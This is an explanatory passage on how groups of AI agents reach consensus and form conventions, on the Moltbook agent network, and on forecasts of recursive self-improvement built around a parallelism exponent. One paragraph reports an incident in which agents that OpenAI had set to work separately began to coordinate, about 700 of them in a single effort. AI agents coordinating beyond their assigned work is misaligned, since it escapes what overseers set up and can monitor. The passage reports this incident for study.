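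Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that m = 0.2 when 30 of 50 agents support "k" and 20 support "z". For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses "k" was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The "majority force" β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they choose at random. With m = 0.2 and β = 1, an agent chooses "k" about 60% of the time, which equals its current share, so the majority tends neither to grow nor to shrink. With β = 3, the agent chooses "k" 77% of the time and the majority grows.

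Full agreement needs a stronger force in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this is below one only if

β > ½ ln N.

De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold, which rises from 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, and the largest group that can agree is the one at which β equals the threshold. Itkin repeated the experiment with other models but looked for a different limit, the size at which β falls to 1 and no majority can last.

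| Model | Largest group that fully agrees (De Marzo) | Size at which β falls to 1 (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | about 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | no limit |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit |

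More capable models generally had higher limits, though GPT-4o's was far below that of the slightly older GPT-4 Turbo. The exact limits are uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run, and Itkin doesn't claim that his figures match the earlier ones. He cites De Marzo and colleagues' limit of about 50 for Llama 3 70B, and his own figure for a later version is about 30 times as high.

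De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships that a person can maintain. But their agents only had to read a list and choose a letter, and no people took the same test. The requirement of full agreement is also strict. With β = 3, a group of 1,000 would fail to meet it even though only two or three agents would dissent at a time.

Itkin's most useful finding is that software can remove the limit by counting the opinions for the model. When he gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side along with the list, its majority force no longer fell as the group grew. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion in a long list when asked directly, and De Marzo and colleagues found little difference in simple counting. The model seems able to count the opinions but doesn't do so reliably when asked which one it supports.

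Agreement is harder when agents have more than two options and have to negotiate. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents exchange messages with the whole group to settle on a number. None of the agents had a preference for any number, yet agreement was unreliable and became less likely as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions.

### Conventions without a leader

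Agents can also reach agreement as a group when none of them sees the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, paired agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and wasn't told in its prompt that it belonged to a population.

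In groups of 24, all the agents settled on the same letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds. Size probably mattered less than in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment because each agent had five meetings to read about regardless of group size.

The groups also developed preferences that their individual members didn't have. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is consistent with chance. By the third meeting they picked it 56.3% of the time, because the model responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M, and testing agents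 one at a time, before they have any history, would miss them.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had found that a minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

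Shared conventions could help a team of coding agents, since some of Cursor's planners built the same thing in incompatible ways. But the letters in this game are all equally good, so the experiment doesn't show that a group would settle on the better of two designs. If one stubborn agent can overturn a good convention, a large team may also need written rules that its members can check.

### Moltbook and an unplanned group

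Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic groups. Its homepage listed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). These counts imply that at least 1.3 million agents, almost half of the total, had never posted, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many took part.

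*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than researchers have seen in human social and economic systems. With votes this concentrated, other agents could easily miss a useful discovery by an ordinary member.

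It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves. Most have other jobs, such as acting as someone's personal assistant, and their owners may tell them what to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social at all or mostly a performance. The agents on Moltbook also have no common task, so its size is little evidence of how well millions of agents could work together.

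Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which agents that OpenAI had set to work separately began to coordinate. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined a single effort.

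## What forecasts of AI progress assume about parallel AI researchers

Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. No experiment has tested a team that large. Forecasters therefore have to assume how much faster AI would improve with more researchers working in parallel, and they mostly base that assumption on the history of human research.

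### The parallelism exponent

The usual assumption is that when N researchers work at the same time, the pace of research is proportional to

N^λ,

where λ is the parallelism exponent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, each doubling helps less than that, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

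| Increase in copies | Pace at λ = 1 | Pace at λ = 0.5 | Pace at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

Even at λ = 0.25, this curve has no plateau. Each doubling of the workforce makes research 19% faster, regardless of the workforce's starting size.

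Research also has diminishing returns of a second kind, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances. A standard model by the economist Charles Jones includes both. If S is the quality of AI software, its growth rate is proportional to

N^λ / S^β,

where β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. The distinction matters for AI because a company could increase N a hundredfold in a short time, before the second effect had made much difference.

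### Where the models get their values

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a company that has automated all of its AI research and gets no additional chips. They combine λ with a second exponent, α, which represents how much research depends on thinking rather than on computation for experiments. A hundredfold increase in thinking then multiplies the pace of research by 100^(λα).

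Davidson and Houlden's other assumptions give a rough idea of the size of λα. At the start of the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a human, so the total amount of thinking rises 900-fold. Their median estimate is that software would then improve eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32 times. Since 900^0.31 is about 8, the median implies an exponent of about 0.3, and the range implies 0.1 to 0.5. The exponent for copies alone is probably lower, since one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast is less likely to duplicate work than 30 researchers are. The estimated speed-ups come from surveys of AI researchers, a list of improvements that automated researchers might make, and a simple economic formula, not from measurements of agents working in teams.

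Whether progress then speeds up further depends on

r = λα / β.

If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, based mainly on how fast human research effort and AI software have grown. If agents' exponent were only a sixth lower than the one behind the median estimate, and β stayed the same, r would fall to 1.0 and progress would no longer accelerate.

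An earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also relies on human data. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that r was about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

The report illustrates the feedback loop with a toy model in which twice as many AI systems write twice as many papers, so λ = 1. But its informal forecast implies a much lower exponent. Eth and Davidson guess that automated researchers would contribute "orders of magnitude" more work than people do, and that the efficiency of AI software would double every one or two months instead of about every six. If work increased a hundredfold, this three- to sixfold speedup would imply an exponent between 0.24 and 0.39. A larger increase in work would imply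 a lower exponent.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include λ in their equations but don't assign it a value. They need only the combined return to research, λ/β, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the computation available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so the combined return is about 1.

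That ratio alone does not determine λ. It equals 1 when λ and β are both 0.5, and also when both are 0.25. Yet a hundred times as many researchers would immediately make progress ten times as fast in the first case and only 3.2 times as fast in the second.

Assuming a combined return of 1, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. They estimate that a one-point rise actually raises effort by no more than about 9%, based on spreading the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If λ were half as large for agents as for people, and β were the same, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 31%. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR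 (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

According to Davidson and Houlden, Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario relies less on returns to research and more on how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Converting those times into dates still requires a guess about how much AI researchers would speed up the work, including the effect of their number. The median forecast is eight months from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that those eight months would contain six years of progress at recent rates, which is about nine times the normal pace. Their own model gives a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

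### Why the exponent may not stay constant

Standard growth models, including the one that Davidson and Houlden use, treat λ as a constant, so in these models enough researchers could make research go at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. His example is a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times.

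Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the "parallelization technology" available to divide, coordinate and combine their work, whichever is scarcer. A harness for agent teams is one example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the older models' conclusions still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion in progress may come later or not at all. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them, so human data can't show which will happen.

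A shortage of computation for experiments could also impose a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument with a formula in which thinking and computation can replace each other only to a limited extent. If N is the number of AI researchers relative to the start, computation stays fixed, and the two have equal weight, the pace of research is

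(½ · N^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ),

where a negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, the formula gives:

| AI researchers, relative to the start | Pace of research | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 32 | |

Forethought puts the maximum at about 30. Under this formula, a million researchers would work 24 times as fast as one. An experimenter who measured only the first hundredfold increase in researchers would find an exponent of 0.39 and, by treating it as constant, would predict that a million would work more than 200 times as fast.

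Nobody knows the right value of ρ. Davidson and Houlden assume it is zero, which removes the ceiling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate ρ from AI companies' spending was inconclusive.

### An exponent from the pandoc runs

The *Agensh* runs on pandoc offer one of the few chances to calculate an exponent from agents. As Zhan and colleagues report, teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed a score of 30% at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore three times as fast, which gives

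λ = log 3 / log 16 ≈ 0.40.

This is close to the values implied by the forecasts, but the agreement is weak evidence for them. The 8-agent team could have passed 30% at any time between 60 and 90 minutes, and the 128-agent team at any time in the first 30 minutes. The true ratio of their speeds could therefore be barely above 2, which would make the exponent about 0.25, or much higher than 3. The 32-agent team doesn't narrow the range much, since the exponent is 0.29 from 8 agents to 32 and 0.50 from 32 to 128.

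The calculation also uses the wrong number of agents. Agents joined gradually, so the largest team averaged only about 30 running agents during its first half hour. That is about four times as many as the 8-agent team had, for three times the speed. Counting agents this way raises the exponent from 0.4 to 0.8.

Even an exact figure would apply only to work like rebuilding pandoc, the single task it came from. The agents could check their work against the original program, but AI researchers have no finished version of the next model to compare with. AI researchers also have to test ideas by training models on scarce, shared chips, which the pandoc agents didn't need to do. The estimate covers teams of up to 128 agents, while forecasts apply their exponents to hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

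### What laboratories report about their own agents

AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August.

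The reported effects on research are smaller. The fourfold gain at Anthropic comes from the staff's own estimates for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic says that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That may not amount to eight times the progress, since in the Cursor runs the failing team made 70 times as many commits as the successful one.

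None of these figures isolates the effect of having more agents, because the models improved at the same time. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the extra spending reflects a better model as well as greater use. Spending can also rise without more agents, since one agent can use more tokens or a more expensive model. The companies have also been adding staff and chips quickly. To estimate λ, a laboratory would have to vary the number of agents while keeping the model and the computation for experiments the same, then measure how much research the agents completed.

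### Reasons to expect higher or lower returns

Trammell sees good reasons why AI researchers might work in parallel better than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Zhan and colleagues are even more optimistic and present adding agents as a new way to extend what AI can do. Training might add to the gains, as it did for Xu and colleagues' search teams.

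Better models would also speed up research, but not necessarily by raising the exponent, λ. If every copy becomes twice as productive, a single copy and a thousand copies both do twice as much as before, so λ doesn't change. The exponent rises only if better models also duplicate less work or combine their results more successfully.

The main argument for low returns is that copies of a model think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation but expects developers to overcome it eventually, because neural networks are far easier to alter than human brains. The evidence from agents so far is mixed. Different starting directions greatly improved results in Anthropic's April experiment on alignment research, but different ideas made no difference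 in its August study.

Some steps also have to happen in order. If a ten-week project includes a one-week training run that can't be divided, adding agents can make the project at most ten times as fast. More chips would allow more training runs at once, but each would still take a week unless the chips or algorithms became faster.

The need to check results may also limit large teams. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Thousands of agents can test their own ideas when scoring is automatic, but if a person has to read every result, that person soon becomes the bottleneck, as Cognition's customers found when they greatly increased their use of coding agents.

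*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. A hundred such robots would clear the low branches sooner than one, but they would all stop at the same height. Running out of easy improvements is therefore a separate reason for diminishing returns. When progress slows in an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether this is the cause or the agents are getting in one another's way.

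Trammell proposes an experiment to separate the two. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT faster, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

METR has already run part of such a test. According to The Decoder, six AI models worked on an already highly optimised version of NanoGPT, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need about $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement in speed, so $10,000 of human work would improve it by roughly 4%. The models worked separately, so the test measured what agents achieve for a given amount of money but not how much they gain from working together.
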